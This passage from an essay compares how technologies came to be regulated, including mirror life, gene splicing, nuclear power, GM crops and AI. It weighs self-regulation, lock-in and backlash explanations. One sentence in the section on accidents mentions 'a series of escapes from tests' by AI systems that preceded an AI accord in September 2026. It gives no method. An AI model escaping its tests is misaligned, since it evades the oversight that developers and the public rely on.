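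American rules followed in July 2026, 19 months after the warning. The NIH had taken 23 months to issue its guidelines after the 1974 letter. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for experiments that make biological agents more dangerous in certain ways, including, according to a footnote, creating mirror organisms. Researchers who fail to report such work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy does not prohibit purely computational design work. According to another footnote, stopping all American organisations, including private ones, would take a new law. The NIH's 1976 guidelines did not cover all American organisations either.

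The policy came only partly from the 38 scientists. It also carries out an executive order of May 2025 on "gain-of-function" research, which followed years of political argument over whether a laboratory accident had caused the Covid-19 pandemic. The policy contains a ban that experts asked for, but many infectious disease specialists oppose its wider restrictions. *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026) reports their warning that limiting carefully regulated research could weaken preparations for future outbreaks.

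Compliance has been easy so far. The experts who issued the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) puts the technology perhaps 10 to 30 years away. The WHO sees few benefits from it beyond scientific curiosity, because chemists can already make useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria.

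It is harder to agree on which steps toward mirror life to allow. Some scientists think nobody should build a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that makes proteins. A working one could help to manufacture mirror-image drugs, so giving it up would mean losing that possible benefit. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, finds near-agreement with that view but says that preventing mirror life is harder than it sounds.

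### Other explanations

Compliance seems to have depended more on how much money was at stake than on who feared the technology. The biologists who paused in 1974 and the chemists who gave up mirror bacteria had no product to withdraw. AI companies ignored the 2023 call for a pause while competing to sell chatbots, and nanomaterial companies mostly ignored requests for information about products they already sold. Radon is different because nobody makes or sells it, which leaves no company to regulate and few people to blame.

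Accidents changed rules in both kinds of case. Three Mile Island led to new requirements for every American reactor, the Birmingham smallpox death changed a committee of experts, and a series of escapes from tests came before the AI accord of September 2026. BSE is a more doubtful example. Jasanoff dates the change in Britain's regulatory climate to 1996, but the Nuffield working party saw little public anxiety about GM crops almost two years later. The scandal probably weakened trust in officials, and the anxiety came once campaigners and newspapers took up GM crops.

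Open courts and hearings gave American opponents of nuclear power a chance to delay plants, a chance French opponents lacked. Courts and hearings were less useful against GM food. Courts usually need an official decision to review, and most GM foods needed no approval before sale, so there was often no decision to challenge. When the NIH did approve a field test of ice-minus bacteria, Jeremy Rifkin sued and won a delay.

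It also mattered whether people could see and refuse a technology. A British supermarket could remove GM ingredients from its own products without waiting for a law, because its customers could shop elsewhere. Households, by contrast, can't separate nuclear electricity from the rest of their supply. Europeans who refused GM soya accepted insulin from gene-spliced bacteria, which had been on sale since 1982. Both products relied on the same technique, but diabetics needed the insulin.

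### Verdicts

The self-regulation hypothesis fits American gene splicing and little else. Radiologists also wrote their own rules, but regulators and legislators wrote most of the rules for shoe-shop X-rays, nanomaterials and AI. Rules written by experts can be slow to change, too. The principle of keeping radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" came from radiation specialists, and American nuclear plants have followed it for about 50 years. The gene-splicing rules changed quickly because scientists could test the main hazard in mice and bacteria, and one agency could revise the rules without a new law.

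The lock-in hypothesis is partly right about who makes the rules but overstates how long they last. Europe's new law on gene editing will exempt many edited plants from GM rules that date to 1990. Belgium repealed its 2003 nuclear phase-out law in 2025. France passed a law in 2015 that set a target of cutting nuclear power to half of its electricity, and removed the target in 2023. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is shortening hearings and proposing looser radiation rules, after Congress and the president told it to move faster.

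These reversals took longer than the five years it took to exempt K-12, and some are incomplete. Europe still requires full assessment and labels for most GM crops, and the American radiation change was not yet final in late August 2026. But they show that legislatures can undo restrictions when voters want something else more, such as cheap electricity or security of supply. Gene-splicing rules loosened mainly because of evidence about the hazard, while the nuclear reversals happened more because opinions about the benefits changed.

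The backlash hypothesis has the best support, but it needs a qualification. Residents of Cambridge challenged rules that scientists had written without them. Britain, whose committee included unionists and members of the public, had no comparable revolt. But patients never protested against the X-ray rules that radiologists wrote for themselves. People seem to object when they bear a risk for someone else's benefit and have somewhere to complain, such as a city council.

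None of these verdicts can be firm. If two of four technologies got rules from their own profession and two from legislatures entirely by chance, the rules would still match the direction of the gap perfectly one time in six. The cases also influenced one another, since GM food rules grew out of the gene-splicing debate, and both AI researchers and the opponents of mirror life deliberately chose to meet at Asilomar. Most of the cases are famous because people fought over them. A few counterexamples, such as French nuclear power, show that the direction of the gap does not determine the rules. To find out how much it matters, researchers would need a list of technologies chosen without regard to controversy, including the many that neither experts nor the public ever feared.
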